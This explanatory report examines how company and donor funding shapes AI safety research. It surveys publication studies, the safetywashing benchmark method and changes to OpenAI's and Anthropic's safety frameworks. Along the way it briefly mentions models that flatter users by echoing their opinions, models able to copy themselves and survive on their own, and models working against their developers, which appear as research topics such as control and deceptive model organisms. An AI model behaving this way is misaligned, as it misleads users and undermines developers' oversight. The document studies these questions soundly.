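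The Navy cared much less about sea life. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using Alvin, a Navy-funded research submersible, to study huge animals in the deep sea. According to Science News, scientists could have seen such animals in their habitat much sooner if sea life had been a higher priority. According to the book's abstract in the bibliography IsisCB, naval funding created both important areas of knowledge and lasting areas of ignorance.

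Reviewers differ on what the case proves. Briscoe, in *Oceanography*, takes Oreskes to be arguing that a funder's goals probably taint research and that the results may therefore be untrustworthy. Watkins and Ohnesorge, in *Science on a Mission*, their review of the book, describe the narrower question of whether and how the Navy's patronage affected the content of the science. Oreskes's detailed case studies give good evidence that it did. They give less support for general distrust, since the Navy would have gained nothing from a false map of the seabed.

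It is also hard to say how much knowledge was lost because of the Navy's priorities. Without its money, biologists might have had a larger share of the ships and submersibles, but there might have been far fewer vessels. *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the partnership between the Navy and oceanographers fruitful, but a fruitful partnership could still have neglected important subjects.

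### Technology companies and the tobacco comparison

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) argues that large technology companies now influence research on AI ethics in ways that resemble what tobacco companies did. It is named after Project Whitecoat, a covert campaign in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists who might testify against rules on passive smoking.

Abdalla and Abdalla compare the tobacco and technology industries on four aims: appearing socially responsible, influencing universities' decisions, influencing what individual scientists study, and finding sympathetic academics to promote. In 1954, for instance, tobacco companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with people protecting public health, and set up a research committee. Abdalla and Abdalla compare this with the Partnership on AI, which Google, Facebook,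 Microsoft and others founded in 2016. The human rights group Access Now later left the partnership, saying it hadn't found that membership changed the companies' attitudes.

They also point to leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Google itself has argued that funding matters. In 2017 it questioned a critical group's work because Oracle, a rival, funded the group.

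Their main data cover computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They used professors' websites and CVs to find out who had received a grant or award from one of 14 companies, and who had any financial tie, including a past internship or a PhD fellowship. The percentages leave out professors whose funding they couldn't determine.

| Professors | Direct funding: yes / no / unknown | Share | Any tie: yes / no / unknown | Share |
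|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 / 72 / 118 | 52% | 125 / 23 / 119 | 84% |
| Working on AI | 48 / 35 / 52 | 58% | 75 / 10 / 50 | 88% |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 19 / 14 / 16 | 58% | 32 / 1 / 16 | 97% |

The 97% figure counts people who once had a summer job at Google, so it is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds. Mohamed Abdalla would count too, since he discloses a past internship there, and he still wrote this paper. The 58% figure for direct funding is more relevant. Because a third of the ethics group had unknown funding, the true share could be from 39% to 71%. The 58% figure also matches the share for AI professors in general, so there is no sign in these data that companies singled out people who study ethics.

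All four universities are elite institutions that probably attract more company money than most. The study counts grants from any point in a career, so the data don't show that most of these professors depend on companies now. Professors needed only one ethics paper in about five years to be included in the ethics group. The breakdown of ties among AI professors by university doesn't add up to the total, apparently because two of its rows repeat the ethics figures. Most importantly, Abdalla and Abdalla didn't measure whether professors with company money reached different conclusions, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking. Without such a test, the Grey Hoodie data show that companies had an opportunity to influence research, but not whether their funding had an effect.

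Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they can't prove technology companies intend to influence academics, because no lawsuit has exposed those companies' files as lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' files. They used tobacco partly because readers of early drafts couldn't see how funding would sway research, and a comparison that people already felt strongly about made them think about it more critically. The comparison may persuade readers, but it also risks making an ordinary research grant seem more sinister than the evidence warrants.

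### How money influences honest researchers

Funding can influence people without deliberate collusion. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) summarises research on the psychology of conflicts of interest, much of it about doctors. Studies find that small gifts from drug companies affect doctors, who tend to believe they don't. Even a minor favour makes people want to return it. People then justify what they have already decided, so they can be sincere when they say the money made no difference.

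Disclosing a conflict of interest is the usual remedy, but it can backfire. Readers may trust an expert more for being open about a payment, and the expert may feel free to exaggerate after warning them. Hagendorff and Meding still favour disclosure, but it isn't enough by itself.

They expect the influence in machine learning to be mostly on research agendas, with researchers moving, knowingly or not, towards topics that companies find valuable. Their data don't test this prediction. It is plausible because researchers who want a company's grants, jobs or computing power have a reason to choose topics the company likes, and they choose a topic long before they have any results to distort.

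### How well the comparison fits AI

Tobacco companies publicly disputed dangers that they accepted in private. Some AI developers instead acknowledge dangers publicly. Anthropic, for example, warns investors in its prospectus about catastrophic risks from AI. A simple account of companies paying scientists to deny all danger therefore doesn't fit these developers.

A developer can still talk openly about one risk while neglecting another. When it warns that a future model could be dangerously powerful, it also tells customers and investors that it builds powerful models. It gets no such benefit from research showing that a product already on sale should be withdrawn. The closer tobacco parallel may be the industry's funding of basic cancer research, which was useful science but did not examine the industry's own product.

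Navy-funded research is a better comparison for research on faults that customers notice. A developer wants accurate answers about these faults, just as the Navy wanted accurate maps. The developer has much less reason to want a study concluding that it should delay a release or refuse a military contract. If this is right, company-funded safety research could be reliable on the questions it covers and still leave out those whose answers would hurt the company most.

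The AI case is worse than the tobacco case in one respect, because AI developers control access to what researchers need to study. Anyone could buy cigarettes and study the people who smoked them, and the evidence against passive smoking came largely from scientists whom the industry didn't control. Someone studying a closed AI model needs the developer's permission to examine much more than its answers. Abdalla and Abdalla say that critical work on technology companies generally is nearly impossible unless the companies grant access to systems they treat as trade secrets. A developer could therefore prevent an unwelcome study by refusing access, without funding a rival study or hiding any results.

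Critics of the companies have interests too. Bero expects public health groups to emphasise harm, and an AI safety organisation may find it easier to raise money when people are frightened. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that everyone brings interests to research, but a sponsor's money amplifies one set across a whole field. This is a good reason to worry about companies, and also about a dominant philanthropic funder such as Coefficient Giving, even though it has no product to sell.

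The effect of funding on research will be harder to measure in AI than it was in medicine. Most clinical trial reports declare who paid, and trials of similar drugs are often similar enough for researchers to combine their results. Hagendorff and Meding found an explicit conflict of interest statement in only three of more than 10,000 machine learning papers from 2015 to 2019. NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, began requiring authors to disclose funding in 2020, which helps. But researchers still have no agreed way to judge whether a result favours the sponsor. For example, a test that finds a dangerous ability in a model could embarrass the developer or advertise how capable the model is.

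## What AI companies and universities publish on safety

No large studies compare company-funded and independent AI safety research, so researchers have mostly counted papers by the risks they cover, their authors and their funders. These counts can show that a subject gets little attention, but they rarely explain why.

People also disagree about what counts as safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses the simple view that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI counts, and argues that this view conflicts with how many people in the field talk. The simple view would include a study of racial bias in a hospital's software. Someone who reserves the word "safety" for catastrophes would leave such studies out, and would get a very different picture of what companies neglect.

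### Company and university papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) define safety research broadly in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, and collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", then used a language model to discard papers that weren't about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, which a language model sorted into eight categories.

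Strauss and colleagues found that about 16% of company papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 12% of university papers. Because many papers have authors from several institutions, they divided the credit for each paper in proportion to its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. The companies' work was concentrated in alignment and testing, mostly before release, while universities did most of the research on ethics and bias.

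People are most likely to quote the study's finding that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers deal with high-stakes uses and risks. This finding comes from a separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers, not just the safety ones. Each share in this table is the count divided by the total of 3,578 university papers or 1,527 company papers.

| Area | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
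|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

Most of the gap between companies and universities comes from medicine and misinformation, where universities published two to three times as much relative to their output. On accuracy, which includes coding errors and false statements that a model presents as fact, companies published twice as much. This fits the idea that developers study the faults their customers notice.

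The other rows fit this explanation less well. The companies' shares were about the same as the universities' in research on persuasive or addictive products and in research on copyright, over which nearly 30 lawsuits were under way. A company that feared embarrassing findings would presumably avoid both topics. The numbers are tiny, though, and none of the behavioural papers from either group dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

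Universities also have a low total, even though they have no chatbot to protect. One explanation is that companies keep the records of how people use their products, so outsiders have to work with public tests, press reports of incidents and a few old or heavily aggregated collections of conversations. The keyword search also probably missed many papers. Its medical keywords were hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so it could easily miss a paper about diagnosis. It also returned papers that had little to do with harm. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones counted as safety research. None of the eight areas covers military use.

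The companies' generative AI papers average 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers. Strauss and colleagues conclude that a few companies drive the research agenda, but citation totals can depend heavily on a single paper. Their data appear to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, while their total for all of OpenAI's work is 17,709. Neither citations nor paper counts measure quality, and a paper count gives a hasty test of a model the same weight as a careful investigation.

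### What companies have reason to study

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, use a much narrower definition. They looked for technical research on how to develop AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse, and excluded research on systems already in use. They found 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by reading the titles and abstracts. These figures come from the corrected version of the paper, because faulty code had excluded some papers from the first.

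| Approach | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out from a model's internals how it reasons | 19 |
| Robustness | Prevent failures on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Detect and reduce a tendency to seek power | 3 |
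| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe by construction, for instance with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove a model's ability to do dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms | Create small examples of deceptive models to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control | Limit the harm from a model that may be working against its developer | 0 |

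The first two approaches account for 50 of the 80 papers. To explain such differences, Delaney and colleagues asked how each approach might improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Human feedback helps with reputation and usefulness, because it makes a chatbot less likely to offend users and more likely to answer them helpfully. Interpretability might help a company comply with rules that require it to explain decisions made by AI.

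Delaney and colleagues found that companies had published very little on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and thought companies probably wouldn't gain much more reason to pursue them. They thought these approaches might progress slowly unless governments, universities or donors funded them. The forecast was based on their judgement of companies' motives, and testing it would require counting the papers published since July 2024.

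Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the beliefs of the companies' staff out of their analysis. They couldn't tell how the founders' wish to reduce large-scale risks from AI, which all three companies had in common, would affect the choice of topics. The large share of research on human feedback could reflect a company's wish to sell a chatbot, or a researcher's belief that human feedback is the most promising way to make AI safe.

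### Deskilling and addiction

People who rely on AI may lose skills they no longer practise, or become dependent on a chatbot for company. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that the field has overlooked both dangers. They reviewed technical documents from 2022 to 2025 on seven families of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Developers discussed discrimination and hate speech from the start, and have paid more attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in the past two years. They said far less about how relying on AI affects people's minds.

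The pattern at leading AI conferences was similar. In 2025 they published about 18,000 papers, more than 2,000 of them on safety. Ten of the safety papers, or about one in 200, dealt with cognitive or mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard found no papers on deskilling in any of the four years and only two on addiction.

They suggest five reasons for the pattern:

- Companies must first deal with harms that the law already covers.
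- Companies gain from making products that people trust and feel comfortable using.
- Researchers can recognise abusive text when they see it, but a loss of skill develops slowly.
- Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress and publish.
- University researchers follow the companies' agenda.

Only some of these reasons involve commercial interests, and Chalkidis and Søgaard say the list relies heavily on their own perception. The third reason seems especially plausible, because a researcher has to follow people for months to find out whether a chatbot makes them worse at writing, whereas a test for hate speech can run overnight.

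Chalkidis and Søgaard's count also understates the existing research. They checked the matches in company documents by hand, but there were too many conference papers to check this way. More importantly, a psychologist or doctor who studied deskilling would probably publish elsewhere. They cite a *Lancet* journal study of doctors' skills after exposure to AI, and a study of critical thinking from a conference on human-computer interaction. The gap they found is in the technical literature, which matters because the people who publish there build and modify the models.

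### Company authors, money and models

Other studies measure how closely AI research in general is tied to companies. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They used an automated search to label each author's affiliation. Over the whole period, 27.65% of papers had at least one author affiliated with a company. The yearly share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was more than a third in 2024.

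Bosten and Kleinberg say each of these papers has a conflict of interest, meaning that the author's position could make their judgement less reliable, whether or not it does. Only about a tenth of the papers came entirely from company authors, so most were collaborations. The finding that one in three NLP papers has a conflict of interest therefore shows that collaboration is common, but it doesn't measure how often collaboration distorts results. Bosten and Kleinberg propose that authors declare conflicts when they submit a paper, which the main NLP association didn't require.

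Companies can also fund authors they don't employ. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined the funding acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. About 10% of papers from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged company funding, a lower bound because some authors forget to mention it. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none.

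Some of their other results are less impressive than they sound. They report that 12% of company-funded papers had high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. They seem to have calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) by its number of papers. The medians are a fairer comparison, because this method favours small groups. A group that doubled in size with the same pattern of citations would get a lower percentage.

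Gnewuch and colleagues also call company-funded research increasingly insular. Company-funded papers cite other company-funded work about two percentage points more than average, but the tendency to cite work in the same funding category is even stronger among publicly funded papers and unfunded papers. The evidence that company money leads researchers to ignore other work is therefore weak.

Researchers may depend on companies more for models than for money. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) studied a random sample of 100 papers from a leading NLP conference in 2022 and found that 87 used at least one pre-trained model, meaning one that someone else had already trained on a large amount of text. Companies made nearly all such models, so even a university team with no company author or grant would usually start with a company's model.

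Aitken and colleagues also found that the models, datasets and results on which these papers relied came from companies at least three times as often as expected. They expected 13.3% to come from companies, based on companies' share of NLP papers in 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg put that share at 36%, for a somewhat different set of venues, and with that baseline the excess would be much smaller. Aitken and colleagues say their result doesn't prove that companies used their influence to steer the research, which would be capture. To prove that, they would need evidence of intent or a way to know what the same researchers would have done without the companies.

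### When a safety test measures capability

A company could also count ordinary product improvement as safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use that word for passing off gains in capability as progress in safety, and propose a way to find out which benchmarks make it easy. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for scoring models. Their method has four steps:

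1. Collect many models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks and 26 chat models.
2. Rescale the scores so that each benchmark has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise the benchmark with the most spread-out scores would dominate.
3. Combine the benchmarks into one capability score for each model by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. In their data, this single score captured about 71% of the variation among chat models.
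4. Rank the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, then calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the order is the same, −100% if it is reversed, and near 0 if the two are unrelated.

This example uses five of the capability scores that Ren and colleagues published. The two safety tests are imaginary, and a higher score on them means a safer model.

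| Model | Capability score (rank) | Test A (rank) | Test B (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 4.58 (1) | 81 (1) | 60 (4) |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 (2) | 66 (3) | 72 (2) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 (3) | 70 (2) | 55 (5) |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 (4) | 58 (4) | 80 (1) |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 (5) | 41 (5) | 65 (3) |

With n models and no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. For test A, D is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For test B, D is 26 and the correlation is 1 − 156/120, or −30%.

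A developer could raise its score on test A just by training a more capable model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. It couldn't count on this with test B, because scores on that test have a low correlation with capability. But test B isn't necessarily good, since a test that gave random scores would also tend to have a low correlation with capability.

Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. These are some of the results for real safety benchmarks:

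| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
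| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

More capable models knew more about ethics but were also more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues couldn't reliably predict from a benchmark's subject how its scores would correlate with capability. Even within one bias benchmark, BBQ, the correlation was −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the unambiguous ones. BBQ's creators included the unambiguous questions only as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind reported results on them as a measure of safety.

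The results are for models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations could be quite different now, particularly if developers have trained newer models not to flatter users. The sample was also small, and some of the models were closely related, so modest correlations could easily be due to chance.

A more basic limitation is that a correlation across models can't show what a safety technique does to one model. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches the outcomes. Across chat models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, which makes it a poor way to compare different models' honesty about their uncertainty. But it can still be useful for comparing two ways of improving calibration in the same model.

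Overlap between safety and product value can help safety research, because it gives companies a reason to fund it. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique. Companies then adopted it because it also made chatbots more useful. They might never have adopted a technique that reduced harm just as much but made the product worse.

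This is a good reply to the view that commercially useful work can't be real safety work, but a weaker one to Ren and colleagues, whose main concern is whether research improves safety beyond what ordinary progress would bring. If a company would have done the work anyway to improve its product, counting it as safety spending exaggerates how much extra the company is doing. Donors and governments have even less reason to pay for it.

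### Results that companies hold back

All the paper counts leave out research that companies never published. Transformer reports that around 2022, companies including DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what staff could publish, as they turned their research into products. The former OpenAI employee who described the company's review process said most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly free to do research without a commercial use, but thought it would be harder now.

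Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's generative AI publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They think the shift from pure research to building Gemini, Google's main AI model, probably contributed, and they cite reporting by Heikkilä and Morris that the company may be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons. The timing fits both explanations, but publications also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no competing chatbots. Commercial secrecy is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline.

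Gnewuch and colleagues found that the share of conference papers with company funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and suggest that companies were turning to preprints and their own websites. Outsiders can still read this work, but independent reviewers may not have checked it. In Aitken and colleagues' sample, papers with a company author were also less likely to have public code (75%, compared with 94% of university papers).

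Companies can have good reasons to keep safety research secret. Delaney and colleagues note that publishing a defence against attacks on a model may help attackers get round it, whereas publishing interpretability research is relatively harmless. Their table has almost twice as many papers on interpretability as on robustness, and some of that difference may be because companies felt less able to publish their robustness research. Publishing safety research can also help rivals build more capable models. Other work goes unpublished because the researchers don't want the trouble of writing a paper.

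A company can give any of these reasons for withholding a result that would merely embarrass it, so outsiders can't easily tell why it withheld the result. A list of unpublished safety projects, with a short reason for each, would reveal much less than the papers and make the counts far more informative.

Company influence may also affect what people outside the companies feel able to publish. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. The limit can't be absolute, since *The Grey Hoodie Project*, with its comparison to the tobacco industry, appeared at a mainstream AI conference. But it is hard to know how many people decided not to write something similar.

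### Whether donors narrow the agenda too

Some donors, like companies, have strong views about which risks matter. According to Transformer, federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research, so most non-profits in the field turn to donors who worry about what very powerful AI might do. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where money does the most good.

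*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge. A typical newcomer might be a computer science student who joins a reading group, gets career advice from people with similar concerns, takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers on the community's web forums. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these forums and career services, along with forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, reinforce one another and give the community's ideas influence in companies, universities and government. In 2022 much of the money came from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt.

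This is a convincing account of how a donor could affect a field without telling anyone what to conclude. A student who needs a first grant will notice which subjects the prizes and fellowships cover. But Ahmed and colleagues study culture and don't measure how research topics changed as the money arrived. The donors may also have found people who already shared their concerns, just as the tobacco companies could find scientists who already doubted that smoke was harmful.

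Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and concern about existential risk for the neglect of harm from products in use. They argue that people who fear catastrophe tend to see the model as the source of danger, so they study it before release rather than watching what happens to its users. If this is right, donors and companies could push research in the same direction for different reasons. That would also make the paper counts harder to interpret, because either motive could lead to a concentration on alignment.

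Donors also have preferences about methods. In an effective altruism forum post about the AI grants made by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), lukeprog credits most concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, and only a small part to public argument. He may be right, but a researcher whose work was likely to start a public fight with a developer might reasonably wonder how a funder with that view would receive it. Coefficient is by far the largest of these donors, so its views on strategy matter a lot.

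Unlike a developer, a donor can deliberately fund what companies neglect. Delaney and colleagues wrote partly to help donors do this, arguing that funders waste money if they duplicate research companies will do anyway. But neglect alone isn't a sufficient reason to fund an approach, since researchers may have avoided it because it seemed unlikely to work.

A donor would also have to decide how much attention each risk deserves, which can't be determined by counting papers. Strauss and colleagues use lawsuits as a guide to which harms are urgent. This gives more weight to harms that have already happened to identifiable people, and would give none to a catastrophe until it occurred. Delaney and colleagues start from large-scale accidents and misuse, so their table would probably omit a harm such as a chatbot slowly making millions of people worse at their jobs.

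## How company safety commitments changed under competition

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar ones. Because the companies date and archive these documents, anyone can check whether a developer's promises changed as a safeguard went from a distant prospect to a real expense.

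A company may weaken a safety commitment because a rival is catching up, because new evidence has changed its view of the danger, or because it drafted the commitment badly, so the change alone doesn't prove competitive pressure. The company's stated reasons help to distinguish these explanations, though it has an interest in which reasons it gives. Timing also helps, particularly if the change comes just before the commitment would have required the company to do something burdensome.

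Some governments now require developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI address those laws in documents separate from their voluntary frameworks. When OpenAI (2026) published its legally required document in May, it said its voluntary framework was still the foundation for its safety practices, including those that go beyond the law. The companies can therefore still change many of their most important promises on their own.

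### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, in a post called *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. That month, Fortune reported, citing about six people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

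Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* quotes Leike's complaint on leaving OpenAI that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI broke a specific promise, and Leike's account suggests it did so for commercial reasons.

The promise was also badly drafted. Twenty percent of the computing power a company has today is a fixed amount, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. A developer with 100 units would have to give its safety team 20, but if it grew to 1,000 units, the same 20 would be only 2% of the total. OpenAI also published no yearly schedule and no record of the computing power it provided, so outsiders had to rely on leaks to find out whether it was keeping the promise.

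Anthropic has since said that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%, because it excludes the computing power used to serve customers. It also covers only one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work.

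### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

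A reasonable argument for this clause is that OpenAI may protect few people by refusing to give dangerous chemistry advice that anyone can already get from a rival's model. The argument is much weaker for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because a second model that breaks into other companies' computers is an additional danger even if a rival released the first.

The clause also gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else. If several companies had a similar clause, each could use one careless release to justify slightly relaxing its safety commitments. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

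Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and said the revision made testing for the ability to spread disinformation voluntary. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. This timing is consistent with competitive pressure, though better automated tests could also explain the shorter reviews.

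*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on a web forum, focuses more on the framework's vagueness. Its author thinks the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves mostly open how much assurance OpenAI needs. The author also points out that OpenAI hadn't worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, the framework's most dangerous level.

That gap became important sixteen months later. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, so it was setting rules for a valuable model it already had. Commercial pressure on the drafting is likely to be greatest in that situation.

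### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), packages of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

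Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that general commitment. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company had relaxed the policy before.

| Revision | Before | After | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model able to copy itself and survive on its own triggers stricter safeguards | The same ability triggers more testing and faster preparation | The ability, at the level first chosen, didn't need the stricter safeguards |
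| October 2024 | Full testing after three months of improvements | Full testing after six months of improvements, or a fourfold rise in effective computing power | Frequent tests left too little time for better ones |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats don't depend on theft |
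| February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | A promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | One company's restraint may not make the world safer |

Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic gave a reason specific enough to debate. It said it was mainly worried about large numbers of people getting help with weapons, and that they were more likely to get it by tricking the model than by stealing it.

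Anthropic also made the policy stricter in places. In October 2024 it added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and in March 2025 it added another for models that help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

Version 3.0 contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly powerful model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, a situation in which many race models predict that developers will take fewer precautions. Anthropic also expects to often lack the information to know which situation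 it is in.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It removed the pledge in anticipation, so the pledge was never tested.

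Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three further reasons:

- Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which was enough to stop Anthropic from calling the risk low but not enough to show that it was high.
- Governments had done less than it hoped in 2023, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
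- Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company. A report from RAND, a research institute, called the highest standard of security for models "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when the evidence was unclear, so the uncertainty about testing doesn't by itself justify dropping the pledge. The policy was also meant to persuade other companies and governments to act when a threshold was crossed, and the uncertainty does explain why it didn't persuade them.

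The argument that adequate safeguards may be impossible is the most important one, and it can support either side. Anthropic's pledge was badly drafted because it left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, so the company had promised to meet standards without knowing what they would require. But a pledge to pause if safeguards are inadequate is only useful when they are inadequate. If adequate safeguards turn out to be impossible, the original pledge requires a pause. To argue against pausing, Anthropic must also claim that a pause by one company would do more harm than good, which is an argument about competition.

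This further claim could be correct, because a pause by Anthropic might just send its customers to a less careful company. But an unsafe model from Anthropic would still add to the danger, and every other developer could use the same argument to justify continuing.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues that the old promise was less firm than people thought. It says the policy always allowed revisions and warned that Anthropic might remove key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones, but concedes that it was easy to get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". If the exception was always there, version 3.0 mainly made it more prominent. Customers, employees and legislators may still have relied on the promise being as firm as it seemed.

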